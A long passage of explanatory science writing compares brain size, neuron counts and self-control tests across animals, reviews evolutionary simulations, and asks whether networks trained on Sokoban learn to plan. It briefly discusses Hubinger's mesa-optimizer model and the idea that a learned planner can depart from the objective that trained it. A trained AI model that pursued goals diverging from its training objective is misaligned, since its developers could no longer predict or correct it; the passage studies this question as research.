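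The elephant's brain is three times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons, but about 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as the human cortex. The macaque's brain is four times as heavy as the macaw's, but the macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, than the macaque has in its cortex. Olkowicz and colleagues found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. *Bird brains*, a commentary on a study of self-control in birds, suggests that the need to stay light enough to fly favoured small, densely packed neurons.

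The number of neurons in a gram of brain varies widely, even among mammals. By Herculano-Houzel's estimates, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy.

The neocortex ratio compares volumes, but Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can track. The human cortex makes up about four-fifths of the brain's mass but has only about a fifth of its neurons. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that neuron counts in the cortex and cerebellum rise together across mammals, with about 0.26 cortical neurons for each cerebellar neuron. A high neocortex ratio therefore indicates a relatively large cortex but is weak evidence that it holds a large share of the brain's neurons.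 Biologists also cannot calculate the ratio for birds, because birds have no neocortex.

Neuron count seems to be the best of the four measures because neurons do the computing, but two brains with equal counts may still compute different amounts. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack the long-range connections of mammalian pyramidal neurons and would need more neurons for the same computation.

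### A behavioural test of 36 species

In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues compared behaviour directly by giving two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube through its side opening. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube and counted how often, in ten trials, the animal used the opening instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in container A three times in a row. The experimenters then hid food in A again, moved it to container B in full view of the animal, and let the animal search once.

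Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, explaining between 43% and 60% of the variation among species in the cylinder task and in a score that combined both tasks. Brain volume relative to body size explained only 3% of the variation in the combined score. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample but the lowest score on the A-not-B task, and brain volume predicted scores on that task well only when MacLean and colleagues excluded the elephant.

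Body size may explain part of this result. Across all species, a model with brain volume fitted the combined scores hardly better than a model with body mass alone. Their AIC values differed by 0.77, and statisticians usually ignore differences under 2. Among primates the difference was 3.12, so the case for brain volume is stronger there.

MacLean and colleagues then tested the ecological and social hypotheses on the primates. Species that eat more kinds of food did better. The percentage of fruit in the diet, home range size and group size did not predict performance, whether group size counted the whole group or only the animals that forage together. A model with brain volume and dietary breadth explained 80% of the variation in performance, and dietary breadth contributed more than brain volume. The model covers only about 14 species, so the 80% is probably too high for primates in general.

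This gives some support to an ecological explanation, but not to Milton's version, which depends on remembering fruit trees. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. MacLean and colleagues suggest that flexible animals are better at exploiting new foods when food is scarce, or that a broad diet supplies the energy for a large brain. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in individual pheasants, where birds that did poorly on similar tasks had wider diets.

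The lack of an effect of group size is weaker evidence against the social hypothesis than it seems, because neither task involves a rival or an ally. MacLean and colleagues note that lemur species from larger groups are better at noticing where a competitor is looking, but no better at a non-social test of self-control.

### Why self-control is not planning

Psychologists usually define self-control as turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Michael Beran objects that MacLean's tasks measure something narrower, the ability to hold back a movement. Planning demands more than either because it requires an animal to compare possible futures.

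A program could pass both tests by following two fixed rules, to search wherever food last disappeared and to approach a tube from its open end, without ever comparing two possible futures. A good planner might fail the cylinder task because it has trouble seeing transparent plastic. The tasks are still relevant, because an animal that always acts on its first impulse cannot carry out a plan, but they test only one of the abilities planning requires.

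Results from birds also weaken the link between brain size and success on the cylinder task. MacLean's sample included few birds. Kabadayi and colleagues, in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that three species in the crow family did as well as great apes, despite having far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits, whose brains weigh less than a gram, did nearly as well.

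Parrots are a problem for the idea that neuron counts explain the corvids' scores. They have many pallial neurons and are good at waiting for larger rewards, yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* found that four parrot species did much worse than corvids on the cylinder task and improved considerably with practice. Either neuron counts don't predict motor self-regulation well, or the cylinder task is a poor test of it.

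*Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reaches a different conclusion from MacLean's A-not-B data. Only monkeys and apes chose the correct container more often than the one in three expected by chance. But the comparison included only three bird species and one rodent species, so the lack of a clear result in those groups is weak evidence that they cannot do the task.

Innovation, meaning eating new foods or finding new ways to get food, is another possible measure of cognition. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a 2022 study in which Daniel Sol and colleagues estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and found more innovation in species with more pallial neurons. This is better evidence than the cylinder task that neurons help with new problems. But a bird can discover a new food without planning, by trying things at random and repeating what works, much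 as Byrne's young monkey might have learned to scream.

### Do ravens and crows plan?

Corvids offer a more direct test of whether planning needs a large brain. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a puzzle box by dropping a stone into it. They removed the box and later offered the birds a tray with the stone and several useless objects. They returned the box 15 minutes after the birds chose, or 17 hours after in another version. The ravens usually took the stone and used it when the box returned. They did about as well with a token they could exchange for food. A raven's brain weighs less than a twentieth of a chimpanzee's, so this evidence suggests that planning does not require a large brain.

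Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied that the ravens might have learned to like the stone because, unlike the other objects, it had led to food many times during training. Johan Lind, who also worked on the 63 regressions of primate brain size, tested this idea in a 2018 simulation. His simulated animal learned by association, so an object repeatedly followed by food acquired a value of its own. It chose the right object, as real ravens did, without representing the future. The same model reproduced the results of an earlier experiment in which apes saved tools for later use.

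A 2020 experiment by Markus Boeckle and colleagues, including Taylor and Suddendorf, dealt with part of this objection. The researchers showed New Caledonian crows one of two baited devices. Five minutes later the crows chose among five objects, and ten minutes after that they could use the device. The crows chose the tool that fitted the device they had seen over a tool that had worked on other occasions, which a general liking for useful tools cannot explain. Still, a crow could succeed by remembering the device and associating it with the right tool, without imagining itself using the tool, and the experiment involved only a few birds.

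Both interpretations weaken the case for using brain size as a measure of planning. If the crows plan, a brain of a few grams is enough for planning. If association explains their choices, similar tests are weak evidence of planning in apes, so the claim that larger-brained species plan more loses some of its support.

### Why network size does not record selection

Differences in brain size between individuals are partly heritable, so average brain size increases over generations if the benefits of a larger brain outweigh the extra energy it needs. A large brain is therefore evidence of past selection, even when nobody knows what was selected for.

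Designers usually choose the number of parameters in an artificial network before training starts, according to their budget and hardware. The parameters are mostly weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. Gradient descent changes the values of the weights but not their number. If a developer trains one copy of a network on a single maze and another on a million mazes, it may be that only the second learns to search, but both will have the same number of parameters.

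Network size is not always fixed before training. Some training methods add or remove units, and in some simulations of evolution the network's size evolves. Developers also choose larger networks when earlier ones have performed well, which is a loose form of selection across generations of models. This selection shows which designs performed well enough to justify their computing costs, but not whether variety, opponents or human text produced any particular ability.

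Researchers comparing training pressures have to keep network size fixed and look at what each network learned. A small network can plan in the puzzle game Sokoban, so planning does not require a large network.

### Parameters, training compute and time to think

People often use three quantities to describe the size of an AI system. For an ordinary language model that uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two.

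| Quantity | Example for a model with 100 billion parameters | Closest biological counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹¹ weights | Connections between neurons |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁴ operations for 10 trillion tokens | The evolution and learning that shaped a brain |
| Computation per decision | 2 × 10¹² operations for a 10-token answer; 2 × 10¹⁵ if the model generates 10,000 tokens | Time to think |

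A neural network's parameters are more like synapses, the connections between neurons, than like neurons themselves, which are closer to the network's units. People often compare parameters with neurons because both indicate the size of a system, but the number of parameters can grow much faster than the number of units. If each of 1,000 units in one layer connects to each of 1,000 units in the next, there are a million weights. Doubling the number of units in both layers quadruples the number of weights.

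Computation per decision is the measure most directly connected with planning. A planner has to predict the result of one action before it can consider the next, so planning takes sequential steps. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, computing power at run time limits how much search the system can do. A network with many parameters may still have to rely on tuned responses if it has little time to compute, while a smaller network that runs for longer may be able to search.

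Recent AI progress shows that capability can improve without a matching increase in parameter count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Better algorithms also reduce the training compute needed for a given level of capability, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later.

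In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

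Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan attributes these differences to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Reasoning models also compute for longer before they answer, so o3's higher score could come from its training, the extra computation, or both. Neither score shows whether a model searches among possible futures or has learned good step-by-step habits.

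### Pope's objection to evolutionary comparisons

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution and gradient descent differ too much for us to draw conclusions about one from the other. He mainly disputes the forecast that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, as human capabilities did once culture began to accumulate.

Pope starts from the difference in speed between evolution and learning. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. But what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes are passed on. Human culture got around this by passing on some of what people learn. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Gradient descent has no comparable loss between generations, because it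 adjusts the network itself and keeps the result of each step.

Hubinger and colleagues use humans who choose not to have children to show how a learned system can depart from the objective that selected it. Pope replies that each person's brain learns afresh from the surroundings it grows up in, so a modern human is the product of a new training run rather than an ancient human moved to a new environment. He therefore considers the comparison poor evidence about how one trained network will behave in a new setting. He concludes that nobody should cite an evolutionary event in forecasts about AI if the mechanism behind it is understood and is absent from AI training.

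Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence. Dismissing evolution on those grounds would, if the standard were applied consistently, rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope also draws too sharp a contrast between humans and other species, since many animals copy one another, as chimpanzees do when they learn to fish for termites. Copying does not, however, remove the difference between adjusting genes and adjusting a network directly.

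Pope's argument is weaker against predictions about mesa-optimizers. He uses "inner optimizer" to mean a learner, such as a brain, that keeps changing its own connections. A mesa-optimizer only needs to search among options, and a network can do that while its weights stay fixed. The number of learning steps a brain takes per generation therefore has little bearing on whether gradient descent will produce a planner.

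His demand for a mechanism is reasonable, however, and the toy model of search partly meets it. The model predicts search when there are too many situations to tune for separately, which can be true in a training run as well as in the wild. No such mechanism yet explains the link between dietary breadth and the cylinder task, so that link gives developers much less guidance.

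## Simulated evolution with one pressure varied at a time

Biologists can't raise one lineage of monkeys on fruit and another on leaves for a million years, so they have to study existing species, in which diet and social life vary together. In a computer simulation, a researcher can evolve one population of animals under a pressure and another without it, keep everything else the same, and repeat both runs many times to see how much of the difference was due to chance.

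Most of these experiments use neuro-evolution. The program starts with a population of random neural networks, lets each one control a simulated animal (an agent) and scores how well the agent does. High scorers leave more offspring, which inherit their parents' networks with a few random mutations. In many versions, mutations can add or remove units and connections, so network size also evolves, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for brain size. Mathematical models of human brain growth instead use equations for how a growing body divides its energy. A simulation can show that a pressure is enough to produce larger networks in a certain kind of world, but not that the same pressure acted on primates.

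### Repeated games and the value of memory

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested the social hypothesis with two games in which a pair of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs per round were:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
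| One defects | Defector 7, cooperator 1 | Defector 8, cooperator 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so cooperation dies out. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck, so some cooperation survives even in single rounds. If k of 50 players cooperate, a cooperator earns 2 + 3(k − 1)/49 on average and a defector earns 1 + 7k/49. These payoffs are equal at k = 11.5, or 23% of the population.

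In a repeated game, a player can respond to what the other player did. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could evolve up to ten processing units, each with an optional memory unit that stored that processing unit's previous state. A network with no units always cooperated or always defected. Fitness was the average payoff per round minus a penalty for each unit. In every generation, all 50 individuals played one another. McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of each game, each lasting 50,000 generations.

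They measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and number of units, which is positive when individuals with larger networks are fitter. This selection was strongest when cooperation was rising above the single-round level. The population then contains both cooperators and defectors, and a network that can tell them apart does well. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that copies its opponent's last move ("tit-for-tat") scores 6 a round against another tit-for-tat player and loses out to a defector only once. When nearly everyone cooperates, players that always cooperate do just as well without the fitness penalty for memory. These constant cooperators spread, defectors exploit them, and cooperation collapses before the cycle starts again.

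The experiment also produced something like Humphrey's ratchet. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more of the population played strategies resembling tit-for-tat (a correlation of 0.20). In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation was 0.55 when more than half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when fewer were. Some networks forgave a single defection, and others cooperated at first to exploit their opponents later. McNally and colleagues attribute the arms race to this changing mix of opponents, since no single strategy stayed best for long.

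This is good evidence that rivals can select for larger networks even when size carries a penalty. It doesn't show that they do so more strongly than scattered food would, because there was no foraging task for comparison. The extra units provided memory, which is a simpler ability than planning. A network can play tit-for-tat, or forgive one defection in two, without predicting what its opponent will do next.

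### When company makes a small network enough

Group life might also reduce what each brain has to do. Human brains seem to have shrunk when people began to live in large farming settlements, and some social insects have smaller brains than their solitary relatives. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021), in *Shrunken Social Brains?*, explored this with simulated agents that had two or three neurons and lived alone or in pairs whose members could hear each other. Each of the four conditions had ten runs of 2,000 generations.

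The agents had no task, and selection favoured high neural entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly a network's activity spreads over its possible states. Entropy was higher in pairs than in solitary agents, and higher with three neurons than with two. Paired agents with two neurons and solitary agents with three did not differ significantly in entropy (p = 0.79), but with only ten runs per condition, this is weak evidence that their entropy is equal.

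A larger problem is that the solitary agents received no input at all. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues acknowledge that richer input could explain the difference. In an earlier study, they found high complexity in agents whose partner did not respond to them. Selection also acted on each pair as a unit, which removed any rivalry between partners. Finally, entropy is a poor measure of planning, since random activity scores higher than an orderly comparison of options.

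Two experiments evolved groups of agents to perform tasks. Nagar, Furman and Nitschke (2019), in *The Cost of Big Brains in Groups*, evolved controllers for teams of robots with an energy penalty on network size, to find out when complex networks evolve without making the team less effective. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues describe the results as similar to their own. Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2018), in *How swarm size during evolution impacts the behavior, generalizability, and brain complexity*, varied the number of agents that evolved together on a navigation task. A balanced swarm produced the most flexible behaviour and more complex networks. This suggests that group size matters even when agents aren't trying to outwit each other, perhaps because other agents are moving obstacles.

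### Changing seasons

The main ecological idea that researchers have tested in simulations is the cognitive buffer hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals survive changing conditions, for instance by finding new food when the usual kind runs out. The evidence comes largely from birds. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared over 1,200 species and found that those living with more environmental variation had larger brains for their body size.

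The colonization account explains the same pattern by proposing that brains first grew in stable habitats, for whatever reason, and later allowed birds to move into variable ones. Trevor Fristoe and colleagues reported in 2017 that birds' brains had usually grown before the move. Birds can also survive hard winters without a large brain. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, looked at 2,062 species and found both large-brained and small-brained birds in the most variable places. The small-brained birds had large bodies and ate food that was hard to digest but easy to find.

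*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) tested the cognitive buffer hypothesis on a 20×20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items. Agents could see the colours of nearby items. They gained a point for eating food and lost one for eating poison. An episode lasted 100 steps and had one to four seasons, each with its own colours for food and poison. In half the experiments, energy use rose in proportion to network size.

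Without that cost, the number of seasons did not significantly affect network size. With it, more seasons led to smaller networks (correlation −0.43), the opposite of what the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. The researchers concluded that the results fit the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that a brain can grow only if the animal takes in more energy or spends less on its other organs. Agents in the four-season world gathered about 3.6 fewer items, net of poison, than those in the one-season world.

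However, the seasons in this experiment were a weak test of flexibility. Within a run, four colours always meant food and the other four always meant poison, so an agent could do well in all four seasons by learning a fixed list of eight colours. In terms of Hubinger's toy model, the four seasons added very little to N, the number of situations that need different behaviour.

### Large networks from stable worlds

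If changing seasons favour small networks, why do so many birds in variable habitats have large brains? In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke tested the colonization account by giving populations different histories. They used a smaller 10×10 grid, again with ten edible and ten poisonous items and episodes of 100 steps. Agents saw a 7×7 window of colours, their own location and their last reward. The energy an agent used per step was

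E = 0.01 × (current network size / initial network size)

where size is the number of connections plus the number of units other than inputs. A network of the original size therefore used one food item's worth of energy per episode, and a network twice as large used two.

Each population contained 150 genomes and evolved for 1,100 generations, with 20 runs per condition. There were three histories:

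- four seasons from the start
- one season for 200 generations, then a sudden change to four
- one, two and three seasons for 100 generations each, then four

In the predictable version, each season brought back the same colours. In the unpredictable version, the program drew new colours at every change of season, so an agent had about 25 steps to work out what was edible before they changed again. Agents could learn during their lives through changes in the strength of connections that had just been active when reward rose above its recent average. The next generation did not inherit these changes.

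The table compares populations that began in a static world with those that had four seasons from the start.

| Seasons | Change from static world | Final network size | Food gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Sudden | Larger | No significant difference |
| Predictable | Gradual | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Unpredictable | Sudden | Larger | More |
| Unpredictable | Gradual | Larger | More |

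Changing seasons did not reliably select for larger networks. Networks that first evolved in a static world shrank after the seasons began, but they were still larger at the end in three of the four comparisons. They also gathered more food under unpredictable change. Heesom-Green and colleagues take this as support for the colonization account.

Networks didn't grow much in the static world, though. The correlation between generation and size there was only 0.037, while networks shrank in the changing worlds. Networks started with about half of all possible connections between inputs and outputs, so they had many to lose, and the static world mainly slowed that loss. Populations with a static history also spent less time under four seasons (900 generations after a sudden change and 800 after a gradual one, compared with 1,100 for the others), and might have lost more connections if the runs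 had continued.

The experiment also does not show that the larger networks caused the better foraging. A population that spends its first 100 or 200 generations in an easy world can evolve ways to approach food and avoid poison before it has to handle changing colours. Teachers and AI developers use easy-to-hard sequences for the same reason. Separating the two explanations would require pruning the larger networks to the size of the others and checking whether they still gathered more food.

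### How the cost of size decides the result

Making simulated networks use energy is more realistic, because real brains use a lot of it. But researchers have to choose how much energy the networks use, and that choice can determine which environment produces the larger networks.

Two invented worlds illustrate how the best network size can depend on the environment, where s is the size in hundreds of connections. In the stable world, another hundred connections bring in 10 − s extra food items, so the benefit starts high but soon runs out. In the changing world, they bring in 6 − s/5, which is less at first but declines slowly because there is more to learn. If every hundred connections requires c food items, growth is worthwhile until the gain falls to c, so the best s is 10 − c in the stable world and 5(6 − c) in the changing one.

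| Cost of 100 connections | Best size, stable world | Best size, changing world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 items | 1,000 connections | 3,000 connections |
| 1 item | 900 | 2,500 |
| 5 items | 500 | 500 |
| 6 items | 400 | 0 |

The same simulated environment appears to support the cognitive buffer hypothesis when the penalty for cognition is low and to contradict it when the penalty is high. Heesom-Green and colleagues used one penalty formula in their 2025 experiment and said they were testing others. Until they report those results, their findings apply to that formula and may not apply to changing environments in general.

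How an experiment penalizes network size also matters. In the 2025 experiment no agent could starve, and the 15 fittest of 150 reproduced however much food they had found. An extra connection therefore carried the same penalty for an agent that found little food as for one that found a lot, and whether it was worth having depended on how much food it brought in. This makes the expensive brain hypothesis a doubtful explanation of the result, because that hypothesis concerns animals that cannot get enough energy to support a larger brain. The networks in seasonal worlds probably stayed small because additional connections were less useful there.

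Removing the penalty for network size also leaves a test biased. In the half of the experiment without the penalty, mutation had a 50% chance of adding a unit and no chance of deleting one directly, so networks grew in every environment. They ended up larger than the penalized networks but gathered no more food. Much of the growth was therefore useless and could have hidden any difference in the size each environment required.

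In other simulations, networks shrink even without a penalty for size. Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015), in *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, evolved agents that had to decide which of two sources was sending them noisy signals. In the easiest condition 90% of the signals' digits pointed to the right source, and in the hardest only 60% did. The researchers ran 100 populations in each of 63 conditions for 10,000 generations. Networks started with 25 to 30 connections. In the researchers' example conditions, they ended with about 15 to 20 on easy problems, 25 to 30 on medium ones and nearly 35 on hard ones, where they still seemed to be growing.

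Kvam and colleagues suggest that the networks on easy problems shrank because of mutation. A mutation can break any connection that a decision depends on, so a simpler network is safer if it performs equally well. The larger networks were useful on hard problems because they gave weight to a long series of signals, while networks on easy problems relied mostly on the last few.

Networks evolved to be larger on Kvam's difficult problems, but smaller when Heesom-Green added seasons in a simulation that penalized size. These results are compatible. Extra connections clearly helped in Kvam's task because they let a network add up weak evidence. More seasons made foraging harder but may not have made extra connections more useful. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor predictor of network size. Adding up evidence about the current situation also isn't planning, because it doesn't involve predicting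 the results of an action.

### Foraging with other agents around

Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026), in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, put food and companions in the same world, with 30 to 70 foragers and 40 to 60 items of food and poison. Every agent carried a beacon whose brightness depended on its energy, so others could in principle follow those that were eating well. The researchers ran each of ten combinations of inputs 20 times in each of 100 environments, and counted how many of the 20,000 runs reached a target score within 120 generations.

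Agents that sensed only items and their own energy did best. Those that also sensed the beacons came second, and those that sensed beacons but not food almost never reached the target. Another 50 runs with beacons and no food information, each lasting 1,000 generations, produced no successes.

The reason was that foraging was too easy. An agent could succeed by walking to the nearest item, which required only a direct connection from the item's coordinates to the agent's movements. It didn't need to distinguish food from poison. Where food was twice as common as poison, the agent would gain 20 points and lose 10 for every three items it ate, on average. Of the runs that reached the target with only direct information, about one in ten did so in the first generation, before any evolution had occurred. Further inputs mostly added information that the networks had to ignore.

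Charterton and colleagues accept that their environment was too simple, and conclude that agents are unlikely to evolve the use of social information where an easier method works. Similarly, in an AI training run, other agents put no pressure on a learner that can score well by ignoring them. The experiment isn't evidence against the social brain hypothesis, because its agents could not deceive, threaten or help one another, or stop the beacons from showing their energy.

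*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes simulated agents that lived, reproduced and died without a score to maximize, unlike OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which trained for a fixed objective. The agents needed water, energy and biomass (the material for building offspring), and a parent with enough of all three could produce a mutated copy of itself. The largest maps had more than a million cells, and the population could exceed 60,000. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article for the institute, shows one such world with 10,000 agents.

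The researchers varied the agents' senses and the size of the map, and looked at behaviour. Network size was not an outcome here, because it depended only on which senses an agent had. Agents with a compass evolved long trips inland for food and back to the water, and did so more reliably on large maps. Agents with vision became better at foraging and at attacking others, whose resources they could then eat. According to Aaron Walsman, who led the project, a large population is less likely to die out through early bad luck, which gives useful behaviour time to spread.

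The agents had no memory, although their trips look planned. Each network chose its next action only from what it sensed at that moment, including how much water and food it was carrying. An agent that went inland when it had plenty of water and went back when it was running low would make much the same trip. Bejjani and colleagues used worlds with both social and ecological pressures and did not set out to compare the two. Even in runs with attacks disabled, agents competed for the same food and blocked one another's way.

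### Prey that plan and prey that follow habits

None of these experiments measured planning. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, built planning into some simulated prey and tested where it helped them survive. On a 15×15 grid, the prey had to reach a safe cell before a predator caught it. The predator moved about 1.5 times as fast as the prey, chased it 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

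Planning prey simulated their own moves and the predator's possible replies, followed the most promising branches, and planned again after every real move. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is also part of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Prey could consider up to 5,000 future states per decision. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 4,100 sequences of six moves, but the shortest route to safety took 14 moves, for which there are about 268 million sequences, so prey had to act without examining most of them.

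Habitual prey chose from complete routes that had worked for planners, preferring those that had succeeded before. They followed the chosen route to the end regardless of what the predator did.

In open surroundings, which Mugan and MacIver compare to mid-water, habit did about as well as planning. With either method, successful prey mostly kept to the edges. Planning helped more when prey could see farther, but the routes it found were so alike that memorizing them was enough. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles. When these were dense, habit again did as well as planning because few routes were possible. At intermediate densities, with a savanna-like mix of open and closed patches, planners survived significantly more often. They hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way, and no single route worked reliably. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shortened the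 planners' vision.

This agrees well with the toy model of search. Intermediate clutter increases the number of situations that need different responses, and stored routes fail in those situations. Danger alone wasn't enough to give planning an advantage, since the same predator hunted the prey in every habitat. Prey also did not need to plan all the time. The survival rate of prey that used habits in poorly connected areas and planned when entering well-connected ones did not differ significantly from that of full-time planners.

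The comparison favours planning. The planners had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, and their computation carried no penalty. The habitual prey could not react to the predator once they had set off. A trained network that doesn't plan could still learn to run behind the nearest obstacle whenever a predator appears, but Mugan and MacIver did not test such prey. They identified a habitat in which planning beats rigid habit. To find out whether planning would develop there without a designer, someone would have to train networks in the same habitat and examine what they compute before each move.

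## Sokoban agents trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles

Mugan and MacIver gave their simulated prey a planning algorithm and asked where it helped. In research on the puzzle game Sokoban, several teams instead trained networks using only rewards and then looked inside them for plans. Sokoban has no opponents or partners, so these networks are the clearest case of planning that developed without social pressure.

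In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. If that corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved, but play continues. An agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it gets a small penalty for every step. A short-sighted agent might push the nearest box onto the nearest target to earn a point immediately, which can block the way for the other three.

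In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a program to generate 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. They also made a harder "medium" set by keeping only levels that an earlier agent had failed ten times in a row. The layout changes between levels, but the rules, the goal and the number of boxes stay the same. The levels don't respond to the learner, so the pressure resembles difficult terrain more than a rival. Episodes last at most 120 steps, so a billion steps of training contain at least 8.3 million episodes, enough to play each training level about nine times.

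### A network that computes several times per move

The network that did best is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). For every square of the board, it stores a set of numbers and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The main version, DRC(3,3), runs through its three layers three times before each move, which makes nine rounds of computation in a row. The stored numbers carry over to the next move.

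Training was "model-free", meaning the network received no simulator of the game and no search procedure. Guez and colleagues compared the network with other general-purpose networks and with some that had built-in planning. The table gives the percentage of test levels each network solved.

| Network | Built-in planning | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
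| Large ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| Value iteration network | Spreads values across the map | 12% | 56% |

The final scores are weak evidence that the DRC plans, because the ResNet, which has no memory between moves, scored within three points of it. Guez and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which trained networks had to stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. This gave the networks more computation but no new information. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

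Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found out why waiting helps. On levels that it could solve only after a wait, the network had been putting its first box on a target about four steps too early. The agent also often walked in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carried a penalty. Forcing it to wait six steps first removed about three-quarters of these circles. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced much of the circling with standing still. Training had apparently taught the agent to give up some reward for time to compute.

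### What fewer training levels changed

Guez and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of 10,000 and 1,000 levels. They compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower.

Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse than those trained on 900,000, even on the levels they had trained on. Although a smaller set is easier to memorize, an agent has to find a solution before it can memorize it. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set helps by offering a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones.

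These results show that variety helps a network solve new levels, and that more computation per move reduces how much variety it needs. They do not show that variety produces planning, because Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour and did not look inside the networks, and the networks that later teams examined internally had trained on the full set. In Hubinger's toy model, 1,000 levels would favour stored responses and 900,000 would favour search. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same network on each set for the same number of steps and looking for plans in each copy. If the copy trained on 1,000 levels also planned, that would count against variety as the explanation.

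### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a DRC(3,3) network trained on the full set of puzzles forms plans internally, whether it evaluates them, and whether they affect its actions.

They trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
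- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never for a given square. The simplest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had 160 adjustable weights, too few to work out a solution themselves. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board, which did far worse. The network had therefore computed something about its own future moves that was not obvious from the board alone.

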